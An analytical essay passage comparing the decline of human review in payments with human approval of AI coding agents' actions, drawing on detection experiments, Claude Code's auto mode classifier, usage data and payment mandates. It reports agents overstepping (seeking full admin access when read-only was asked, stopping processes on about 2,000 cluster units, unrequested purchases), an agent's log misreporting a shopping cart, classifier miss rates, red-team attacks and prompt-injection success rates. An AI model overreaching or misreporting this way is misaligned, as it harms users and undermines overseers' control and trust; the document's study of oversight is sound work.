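In the 2026 edition, merchants estimated that they lost 3.5 percent of their online revenue to payment fraud. They also estimated that 3.5 percent of the orders they accepted were fraudulent, up from 3.0 percent the year before. Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp put card fraud at one transaction in a thousand, a rate 35 times lower. Online purchases are riskier than those in a shop, but the gap probably also reflects the survey's method, which gives a small merchant with a lot of fraud as much weight as a very large one with little. Members of the Council, who are mostly large merchants, reported that 0.3 percent of their accepted orders were fraudulent.

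Comparing these figures with the figures for manual review leads to opposite conclusions, even within the same survey. From 2025 to 2026, the share of orders that people reviewed fell from 23 to 21 percent and the fraud rate rose, which suggests that manual review prevents fraud. But members review far fewer orders by hand than other large merchants, and their fraud rate is less than a tenth as high, which would suggest that manual review is useless or even harmful.

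Neither conclusion is safe. The sample changed between the two years, and merchants also reported using less fraud software. Members screen 83 percent of orders with software, compared with 52 percent at other large merchants, and the two groups sell different goods. Better software may explain members' low fraud, or low fraud may allow them to employ fewer reviewers.

Comparing reviewed and unreviewed orders is even more misleading. It can make review appear to increase fraud, because merchants choose to review orders that look suspicious. In 2011, the fraud rate among orders that merchants accepted after review was 6 percent, ten times the overall rate. A CyberSource manager was right to tell Digital Transactions that "human beings aren't a perfect defense", but these reviewers also had the hardest cases.

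A merchant may also record less fraud because it has stopped looking for it. The average merchant reported 3.8 kinds of fraud, down from 4.2 a year earlier, while merchants cut back on monitoring. The Merchant Risk Council acknowledges that it can't tell whether merchants cut back because there was less fraud or missed more of it because they cut back. The theft of a card usually comes to light when its owner complains, but a merchant may never discover abuse of refunds or discounts.

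The wording of the questions adds to the uncertainty. The survey asked merchants to estimate their "rate of false positives" on orders, and about 40 percent gave a rate above 5 percent. Yet merchants on average reject only 5.2 percent of orders, and a merchant can't wrongly reject more orders than it rejects. Many respondents probably gave mistaken rejections as a share of all rejections, while others gave them as a share of all orders.

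Loss figures for different kinds of payment also count different things. A total for unauthorized payments includes a thief's purchases with a stolen card, but it leaves out a transfer that a fraudster tricked a customer into sending, because the customer authorized it. A bank's figure for check losses may leave out those its customers bore, as in the Rhode Island case. When the UK made banks refund more customers who had been tricked into sending transfers, it moved losses from customers to banks, so the banks' losses could have risen even if the number of frauds had fallen.

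A merchant could measure what its reviewers achieve by randomly choosing which suspicious orders they review. Suppose it sends 1,000 to reviewers and ships another 1,000 without review. Months later, it finds that 150 of the unreviewed orders were fraudulent, while the reviewers declined 250 orders and let through 45 frauds. Since the two groups were alike, the reviewers must have stopped about 105 frauds and turned away about 145 honest customers. At five minutes per order, the reviews took about 83 hours. These numbers are invented, but any merchant with enough orders could run this test if it was willing to accept the fraud losses on the unreviewed orders.

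## Experiments: how well people detect rare bad items

Experimenters plant the bad items themselves, so unlike most merchants, they can count what reviewers catch, miss and wrongly reject. Their results suggest two difficulties for anyone who reviews payments or an AI agent's actions: people miss a larger share of bad items when those items are rare, and they check less when a machine is usually right.

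### Rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers an artificial baggage-screening task. When half the images contained a target, volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets. When only 1 percent did, they missed 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study of possible remedies. At these rates, a clerk inspecting 10,000 checks, 100 of them forged, would miss 30 forgeries, but only seven if the same 100 were mixed with 100 genuine checks.

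Fraud often makes up less than 1 percent of payments, and some kinds of fraud are much rarer than others. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that players searching for illegal items in a game usually missed the rarest ones. Of the 78 kinds of item, 30 appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players spotted these only 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. So a fraud analyst who sees many stolen cards might still miss an unusual scheme.

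Experts at work have the same difficulty. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a single session, where half the scans showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers in their normal work than in that session.

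Rarity seems to affect how much evidence people want before they report a target more than it affects how well they can tell targets from other items. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and separated these two effects. For example, a clerk might mentally rate how suspicious each signature looks from 0 to 10, rejecting anything above 5 when forgeries are common but only those above 7 when they are rare. With the higher threshold, the clerk's ratings are just as good, but more forgeries pass and fewer honest customers get a telephone call about their signature.

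On average, this threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, but ability did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

Other researchers emphasize inattention or haste. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most misses to wandering thoughts. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that many misses disappear if they can correct their last answer. Bank clerks had a similar chance to correct themselves, because they could return a check until the midnight deadline if they had second thoughts about a signature. A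 developer who approves a command that uploads a file can't recall the file afterward.

Comparing signatures is also a different task from searching a suitcase. Caruso and colleagues describe a more similar experiment, in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. People missed more mismatches when mismatches were rare, but only if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Such feedback also made the effect larger across the search experiments, probably because it kept reminding people how rare targets were. Clerks typically heard about a missed forgery weeks later, if at all, so rarity may have affected them less than one would expect from the baggage figures. But radiologists seldom get immediate feedback either, and rarity still made them miss more.

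### When the machine is usually right

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. She called this an "irony of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make this worse, because users have to pursue their own goals while judging actions that arrive faster than anyone can read. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation.

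In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they watch an agent depends on the risk of the task, their trust in the agent, and their own time and fatigue. Watching a reliable agent less closely can be sensible, but it becomes a problem if people can't tell which tasks still need close attention.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this with 36 programmers, who each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed the automated tests, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two it contained a defect that the tests did not catch. The instructions warned that passing the tests did not prove the code met every requirement.

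Participants caught and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39 percent. They were no less confident when they missed a defect, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of those 43 cases. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent and beginners 17 percent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time presumably went into repairs.

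Two thirds of the tasks contained a defect, so rarity can't explain these misses. The participants seem to have treated a passed test as enough evidence. A visible failure may have briefly made them more careful. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task immediately after a failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people. Overall, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a failure, so the pattern needs a larger test.

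People supervising an agent may also look only at the parts of a page it acts on. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied web pages designed to steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Participants did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others, skipping ahead if they disagreed with an action. Their oversight helped, but their attention narrowed to what the agent had selected. A reviewer watching an agent click "Continue" may miss a box the agent should have unticked first.

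### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest direct comparison of people with an automated approver. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval never ran anything dangerous. Auto mode's classifier judged the same commands.

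Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone blocked 800 and a tester alone blocked six, which means both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
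| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The bottom row shows manual review alone. The row above it is more relevant to deciding whether to keep a person as a second check after the classifier. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and testers blocked six of them, about 5 percent. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

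Testers blocked nearly 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked, and a smaller share of those it missed. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, testers would have blocked about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed probably tended to look harmless to people too, much as Citibank's three reviewers shared one misunderstanding. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If there were only a few, one or two especially deceptive ones could explain the overlap.

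Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest. The study also can't separate fatigue from rarity, because 50 harmless prompts both tire a person and teach them to expect another harmless one.

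Neither explanation accounts for the 17 percent. Wolfe's volunteers found 70 percent of targets when only one image in a hundred contained one, but they knew what they were looking for. The testers were trying to finish a coding task, and the prompts interrupted it. They also worked in an environment built for the study, where a destroyed file would not have mattered to them, and some may have assumed that the vendor would not let them do any harm. A developer whose own company's database is at stake would probably read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual.

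The experiment therefore measures habitual review. Anthropic set out to measure this because users approve nearly all prompts in ordinary use. The experiment doesn't measure how well developers would detect dangerous commands if they were asked to look for them and given time to study each one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for either side, which is a more serious gap. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 percent in this test but been useless. Auto mode clearly doesn't block everything, since one customer, Gusto, reports at least one block in only about 10 percent of sessions. But we can't apply the cost rule for review without knowing how many of those blocks were mistaken.

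Anthropic also sells the product it was testing, and the software developer Simon Willison points out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Even so, the difference between 14 and 89 percent is so large that more realistic stakes could narrow it considerably without making habitual clicking the better safeguard.

### Would fewer prompts help?

If too many prompts wear people out, software could handle the safe actions and ask a person about the rest. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and traveling to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example buying a $25 lounge pass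 or reading private messages.

One group was asked to approve every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Members of the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money, and the system then applied these rules.

| | Every action | Model refers some | User's own rules |
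|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The second group had more time per prompt (about 12 seconds instead of eight) and a higher share of overreaching actions among its prompts (70 percent instead of 39 percent), but it didn't block more of them. The model had referred every overreaching action to participants, who then approved 46 percent. The same could happen in auto mode, where developers can overrule many blocks, and a good screen loses much of its value if people approve what it catches.

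Standing rules did worst because people mostly avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Only 15 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group were automatic. Yan added more people to this group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison is weaker than a fully randomized one.

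Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the people who reviewed every action, 88 percent let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Without that action, the approval rates for prompts about overreach are 32, 40 and 61 percent, in the same order. Yan also measured something different from Wolfe or Anthropic, because the prompts described each action in plain language and participants had to decide whether they wanted it rather than spot something hidden.

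### Planted test items

Airports in many countries add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and tell the screener afterwards, mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) examines whether planted items also help people find real ones.

Volunteers looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10 percent of the real images. Adding 50 planted Ts to 250 real images, with feedback on the planted ones, raised detection in the real images without a noticeable increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, T and O, detection rose from 68 to about 76 percent. Eye tracking suggested that people looked sooner at shapes resembling the target planted most often, but did not search more of the image.

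The method's main weakness is that planting only one kind of bad item did not make people better at finding the other kind. An employer that planted only forged signatures could make its clerks better at detecting them, but should not expect the clerks to notice more altered amounts. AI agents can do damage in many ways, so a company would have to keep varying its test commands.

The method also adds a lot of work. One image in six was a test, and at that rate a developer who now answers 100 prompts would have to answer another 20 fake ones. The experiments don't establish whether a much lower rate would work. Anthropic's study shows that the technique is practical for agents, because the vendor could display a dangerous command without any risk that it would run.

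The evidence from medicine is less encouraging. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double reading, in which two people read each scan. Becker and colleagues describe mixed results for double reading and list several measures that failed, including forced delays and showing people which parts of an image they had not looked at. Of the seven remedies that Wolfe's group had tried earlier, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that these also increased false alarms.

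Telling people what they missed may help programmers too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28 percent in the first half to 51 percent in the second. Practice could explain part of the rise, because no comparison group continued without seeing its results.

### Better displays and whole plans

Reviewers might also do better with clearer information. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people checking a web agent's work. In the first, an agent recorded in its log that it had put three items in an online shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. A permission prompt can mislead a reviewer in the same way if the agent requesting permission writes the description.

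The researchers then compared three ways of summarizing what the agent had done. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps and the most with a list of what the task required. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

The final design showed the task's requirements beside the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident when they missed an error. A moderate gain in accuracy might not show up with so few participants. The rise in confidence is still a concern, because a confident reviewer has less reason to look again.

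These results bear on proposals to have people approve an agent's whole plan instead of each action. One plan needs far less attention than 50 prompts, and Claude Code's users reject plans much more often than single commands. A person reading a plan can notice that the agent intends to buy museum tickets from a reseller, but can't tell from the plan whether the agent will later pick the wrong day. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan. A person or program still has to compare the tickets with the request before the agent pays.

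## Records of AI agents in use: how approval of each action has declined

Experiments measure how well people review an agent's actions, but not how many they still review at work, which usage records can help show. The most detailed records cover Claude Code and come from Anthropic, which sells it, so we depend on the company's own counts and should be careful with its interpretation of them.

### Six months from preview to default

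In March 2026, Claude Code still asked by default for approval before every file write and shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). Developers who disliked the interruptions could turn off nearly all prompts, but this left them with almost no protection. That month, Anthropic introduced an optional "middle path" called auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks actions.

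The company then widened access in stages. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) announced auto mode for Pro, a plan for individuals. In early June, Anthropic (2026) offered it to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The most important change was the new default, which took effect in August and which Hall (2026) reported the same day in *PSA*.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
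|---|---|
| March 24 | Preview of auto mode on the Team plan |
| May 18–22 | Available on the Pro plan |
| June 1–5 | Available by choice through three large cloud providers |
| July 10 | General release |
| August 14 | Default for new sessions on individual and Team plans |
| September 28 | Default for new terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan |
| October 22 | Anthropic announces it as the default in most Claude apps on individual and Team plans |

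In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for large organizations, which mostly use the Enterprise plan, so that administrators could review the change. A September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed Manual as the starting mode for Enterprise sessions. On September 28, Anthropic recorded that sessions would start in auto mode "on every plan and provider".

That was still the case in late November, with some exceptions. Organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, start in Manual mode, and any administrator can turn auto mode off. Developers who had already chosen another starting mode keep it unless they accept an offer to switch.

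The situation is less clear for the other Claude apps. Anthropic said in October that it would email Enterprise administrators before making auto mode their default. Anthropic's *Release notes* through November 12 don't mention that change, but they also leave out the October change for other plans, so this is weak evidence that the Enterprise default hasn't changed.

From September 29, some unattended Claude Code sessions, such as scheduled jobs on a company's servers, started in auto mode. Anthropic says they now start in Manual mode again unless someone has chosen otherwise. Since nobody is there to answer a prompt, Claude Code refuses any action that would need one, unless the developer has approved it in advance or set up a program to decide.

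### What users were doing before the default changed

In March, Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August, it put the figure at 97 percent. Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of people answering prompts probably changed too, as some developers moved to auto mode.

A careful reviewer will approve 97 of 100 commands if 97 are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. The experiment with 1,053 testers, who blocked only 13.6 percent of planted dangerous commands, is better evidence of inattention.

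Anthropic contrasts the 3 percent with the 39 percent of plans that users reject. People probably read plans more closely than commands, but the two figures measure different things. A user rejects a plan by choosing "No, keep planning" and telling Claude what to change, which may only mean they prefer a different approach. Refusing a command more often means the user doesn't want the action at all.

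A reviewer who refuses only 3 percent of prompts may still step in fairly often over a long task. Suppose a task produces one plan and 50 command prompts. At Anthropic's rates, users would reject an average of 0.39 plans and 1.5 commands per task. If refusals were independent, about 78 percent of such tasks would include at least one refused command. Real refusals probably cluster in a few difficult sessions, which would lower that figure.

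Many users had also reduced the number of approval prompts by writing their own rules. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had a rule that let the agent run some shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Some rules were narrow, such as allowing one test command. Others allowed any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same as allowing any command.

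Anthropic reports that 5 percent of users had the first kind of broad rule and 43 percent had the second, but it doesn't make clear whether that means all active users or only those who had written rules. If it means all active users, almost half of them had given up most of their review of commands. Otherwise, about 24 percent of active users had.

In addition, 25 percent of interactive sessions started with prompts turned off. The figure is a share of sessions, not people, so a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. Still, nobody approved actions one by one in this large share of use, and the August default did not cause it.

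Whether auto mode reduced review therefore depends on what a developer did before. It replaced a human check with an automated one for developers who had carefully read every prompt, but those who had turned prompts off had no human check to lose. Auto mode also suspends the broad rules while it is on, so it checks commands that those rules would have allowed. Developers who had saved "prompts off" as their default gain the most from switching to auto mode, but they don't switch automatically.

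### How the automated approver sorts actions

Auto mode doesn't send every action to the classifier. In outline, Claude Code goes through these steps:

1. It applies the developer's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder, where the developer can usually review and undo the changes later.
3. It sends most other actions to the classifier, which first makes a quick decision and is inclined to block. If it flags an action, it reasons about it at greater length before making a final decision.
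4. If the classifier still objects, Claude Code blocks the action and gives the agent a reason. The agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task.

The second look in step 3 removes most false alarms. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 actions from its employees' own sessions. The quick decision wrongly flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the longer one reduced this to 0.4 percent. A bank would typically send flagged payments to a fraud analyst. Here the classifier itself rechecks the flagged actions, and any that remain flagged go back to the agent instead of to a person.

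The same version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic wrote that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. It has since changed the classifier's rules and the model that runs it, so these rates may not apply to the current version.

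The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations cannot influence whether it classes an action as safe. A person answering an approval prompt, by contrast, sees a description that the agent may have written.

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. In another, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster, which could have destroyed other people's work. Anthropic chose these examples, so they illustrate what the classifier can catch but not how often it catches it.

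People also test the classifier, which is a form of system review. Apollo Research, a UK company that studies AI safety, spent two weeks attacking it with invented cases. Anthropic made changes and Apollo tested again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Apollo designed difficult cases on purpose, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

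### When a decision returns to a person

After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code resumes ordinary prompts, and auto mode restarts when the developer approves the action in the prompt. The developer can also approve a recently blocked action from a list, but since October 30 Claude Code has allowed this only if the whole action is visible on the screen. This lets the developer review the action carefully, although they can still approve it without reading it.

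In March, if no person was present to take back the decision, Anthropic ended the run once the agent reached the limit. By late November, Claude Code still blocked the action but let the agent keep working. This avoids losing hours of work to a false alarm, but the agent no longer stops after repeated blocks to wait for someone to look.

Claude Code now refuses certain dangerous deletions if nobody answers the approval prompt within two minutes. In the simulator of Brazilian transfers, by contrast, a payment went through if no analyst reached it in time. Refusing a deletion is safer because the agent can propose it again later.

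A small change in November suggests that even a new approval prompt is hard to keep. On November 3, Anthropic added a prompt that asked the user before the agent sent the user's account email address over the network. On November 9, it replaced the prompt with an automatic refusal that applied to far fewer commands. Anthropic said it did this so that other commands and scheduled runs would no longer stop to wait for an answer.

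### Review of finished work

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three companies use auto mode. Anthropic published these accounts to promote the product, but they contain details that usage totals leave out.

Before Anthropic released auto mode, an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, built his own tool to approve an agent's actions. It sent each action to a small model, which approved the routine 90 percent and passed the sensitive ones to a person. He dropped the project when auto mode came out. His design would have kept more human review, because auto mode normally sends a blocked action back to the agent rather than to a person.

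The same engineer once started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that other people can examine before adding it to the main version. In this case, human review has moved from each command to the finished changes. By default, the classifier that approves the agent's commands also blocks it from merging a pull request that no person has approved.

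A pull request is easier to review than hundreds of separate commands because the reviewer can see the result as a whole. But it shows only changes to the code, so if the agent sent a message or deleted a file elsewhere, the pull request may contain no record of it.

The later reviewers may also have more to do. Anthropic reports that on its Team and Enterprise plans, developers who use auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests. If the same people review them in the same total time, they have 20 percent less time for each one. The developers who adopted auto mode may already have been more productive, so it may not account for the whole difference.

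Speed was clearly one of Anthropic's reasons for the change. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. A developer who used to answer a prompt every two minutes would now answer one every 18. Developers can use that time for other work. The Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions at once, so he can't watch any one of them closely.

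Some users keep human approval for work where a mistake would be serious, which is a form of threshold review. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, switches out of auto mode when he works on live systems and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people.

### Was there less harm in auto mode?

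Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model then graded each session for the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, with a severity of at least 7 out of 10 (comparable to deleting records from a live database), occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level tested.

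This evidence is useful because the harm was real, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment could not damage anything. But nobody assigned sessions to the two modes at random, and auto mode was still optional in May and June. If developers, like the engineer at Gusto, switch to manual approval for live systems, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which severe harm is possible. Manual approval could then look worse than auto mode even if it prevented many accidents.

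Other differences could work against auto mode. It allows longer tasks, so its sessions may contain more actions and more chances for something to go wrong. We don't know which of these effects was larger.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report what share of each mode's sessions it flagged. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each mode had 100,000 sessions and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain severe harm. Auto mode would have a lower rate among flagged sessions but more harm overall.

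Anthropic could have settled much of this before August by changing the default for a random half of new users and waiting a few weeks. Payment companies run tests like this, as Ant International did when it randomly assigned live card payments to competing fraud models. Without such a test, the 6.3 and 2.4 percent figures give some reassurance that auto mode was not causing a large increase in severe accidents, but they don't show that it prevented any.

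### OpenAI's Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has similar settings. Auto-review also uses automated approval, and Full Access resembles Claude Code with its prompts turned off. Codex users can therefore also work without approving each action, although the figures above don't measure how many do.

Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to compare how well the two products resist prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. The testers ran each of 72 scenarios ten times.

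| Product and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |
| Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Claude Code, prompts off | 0.09% on average |
| Claude Code, auto mode | None |

With automated approval, successful attacks on Codex fell by more than two thirds, from about 137 in 720 attempts to 42. In Claude Code, the models resisted nearly every attack without automated approval, so it had almost none left to prevent. The results are therefore better evidence about the models than about the two approvers.

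The results may also be out of date. The test used the versions available on July 17, 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results. The test also left out the protections that each company builds into its browser extension. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and its product did better, so a repeat by someone with no stake in either product would be more convincing.

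### From approving a purchase to signing a mandate

People can also approve an action before the agent attempts it. In auto mode, a developer can write that the agent may take a particular risky step, and the classifier can accept this as permission if the message names the action and what makes it dangerous. The permission normally covers the action only once. In November 2025, Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, gained an option that lets the user approve a whole plan, after which the agent finishes the task within that plan without asking again.

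Payment companies have developed a similar arrangement for agents that buy things. It uses a mandate, a recorded instruction that lets an agent make later payments within stated limits. A mortgage customer who authorizes monthly payments gives a similar instruction, but knows the payee and roughly how much each payment will be, whereas a shopping agent may choose the product, the seller and the time.

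Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, handles approval differently depending on whether the customer is present. A customer who is present sees the final cart and approves the items and price with a cryptographic signature, so any later change can be detected. A customer who wants the agent to buy something later signs an instruction in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. The agent can then buy when it finds an offer that meets the conditions, without first showing the customer the cart.

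OpenAI and Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol in the same month and began more cautiously. ChatGPT users could buy from a seller within a conversation, but they still confirmed each purchase. The seller then received a payment token, a substitute for the card number that worked only for that seller and up to a set amount.

Visa and Mastercard had announced their own programs, Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, in April 2025. Both give an agent a token in place of the customer's card number. In Visa's design, the customer can set a spending limit and other conditions, and the network can automatically check every payment against them. The check covers only the conditions that the customer thought to set.

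The following example is invented and doesn't follow any one company's rules. On March 1, the owner of a small office signs a mandate that lets an agent buy printer cartridges for up to $60 per purchase and $150 per month. The agent then attempts four purchases:

| Date | Attempted purchase | Result | Total for March |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Correct cartridge, $48 | Paid | $48 |
| March 10 | Cartridge for the wrong printer, $55 | Paid | $103 |
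| March 12 | Correct cartridge, $75 | Refused, over $60 | $103 |
| March 20 | Correct cartridge, $50 | Refused, total would be $153 | $103 |

The limits allowed the one bad purchase and refused two that the owner might have wanted. They compare amounts, and the wrong cartridge had an acceptable price. A person looking at the cart on March 10 could have noticed the wrong model number, and so could software if the mandate had included a list of the office's printers.

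The monthly limit is still useful because it caps the month's losses at $150, however many mistakes the agent makes. The floor limits on early bank cards didn't cap total losses, because they applied to each purchase separately. With a monthly limit, an owner who reads the statement every month knows in advance that it can show at most $150 in losses. If the owner doesn't read it for three months, the maximum rises to $450.

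### Who pays for the wrong cartridge

A mandate limits how much the agent can spend, but other rules determine who bears the loss. Suppose the owner had used a personal credit card. US law treats a purchase as unauthorized only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. The mandate authorized the agent to buy cartridges for up to $60, so the owner would probably have to pay for the wrong one. The owner could return it or try to recover the money from the company that supplied the agent.

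If the bank had mistakenly paid $75 on March 12, the owner would have a stronger case, because the signed limit is evidence that the agent had no permission to spend that much. The owner's position might be worse with a debit card. The law generally doesn't count a transfer as unauthorized if the customer gave the means of access to whoever made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Both laws were written for human users, and it is uncertain how courts will apply them to software.

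The owner also could not cancel the purchase just because no person had reviewed it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody reviewed what it did.

Sellers have an interest in mandates because they lose most of the disputes that customers label as fraud. A signed mandate would help a seller prove that a customer who disputes a genuine purchase had authorized it. It would be equally good evidence against an honest customer whose agent had misunderstood the instruction. For that customer, the seller's return policy would probably matter more than the $50 cap on liability for card fraud.

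## The argument from payments to AI agents

We can turn the payment record into a forecast about AI agents:

1. Human review of payments shrank under pressures that we can identify, mainly the cost of reviewers, the number of payments and the demand for speed.
2. The same pressures act on the people who approve AI agents' actions.
3. Nothing stronger opposes those pressures.
4. People will therefore stop approving agents' actions one by one. Small, routine actions will go first and larger ones later, until people see mainly exceptions, disputes and finished work.

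This is a prediction about what companies and users will do. Someone could accept it and still think the change harmful, harmless or overdue.

### Why banks stopped reviewing payments

The claim about payments is strongest for checks. Bank of America automated its bookkeeping because it had too many checks and too few bookkeepers. Other banks later stopped inspecting small checks because, as the bank in the Zapata case argued, inspection cost much more than it saved.

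The claim is weaker elsewhere. Online merchants review about a fifth of their orders by hand, much as they did in 2008, and in 2020 Citibank still had three people approve a large loan payment. These reviewers had time to prevent a loss that their employer would bear. So the argument should use a narrower premise, that a business cuts human review when reviewers cost more than they save, or when the payment has to go out before they can check it.

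*Humans in the Loop*, by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), describes the same pressures in other industries. Algorithms complete most stock trades and exploit price differences in millionths of a second, so a firm that had a person approve each trade would lose the advantage. In the first three months of 2020, YouTube removed over 6.1 million videos, about 5.7 million of them after automated flagging. No law required a person to take part in these decisions, and Crootof and colleagues argue that when the law is silent, cost and speed determine whether a person is involved. They consider that silence a policy choice, since lawmakers could require a person to approve every trade.

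### Why the pressure on agents is probably stronger

Unlike a bookkeeper who was tired of comparing signatures, a developer who is tired of permission prompts can turn off the review in seconds, and the developer is also the person who wants the work finished. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already started with the prompts off before auto mode became the default.

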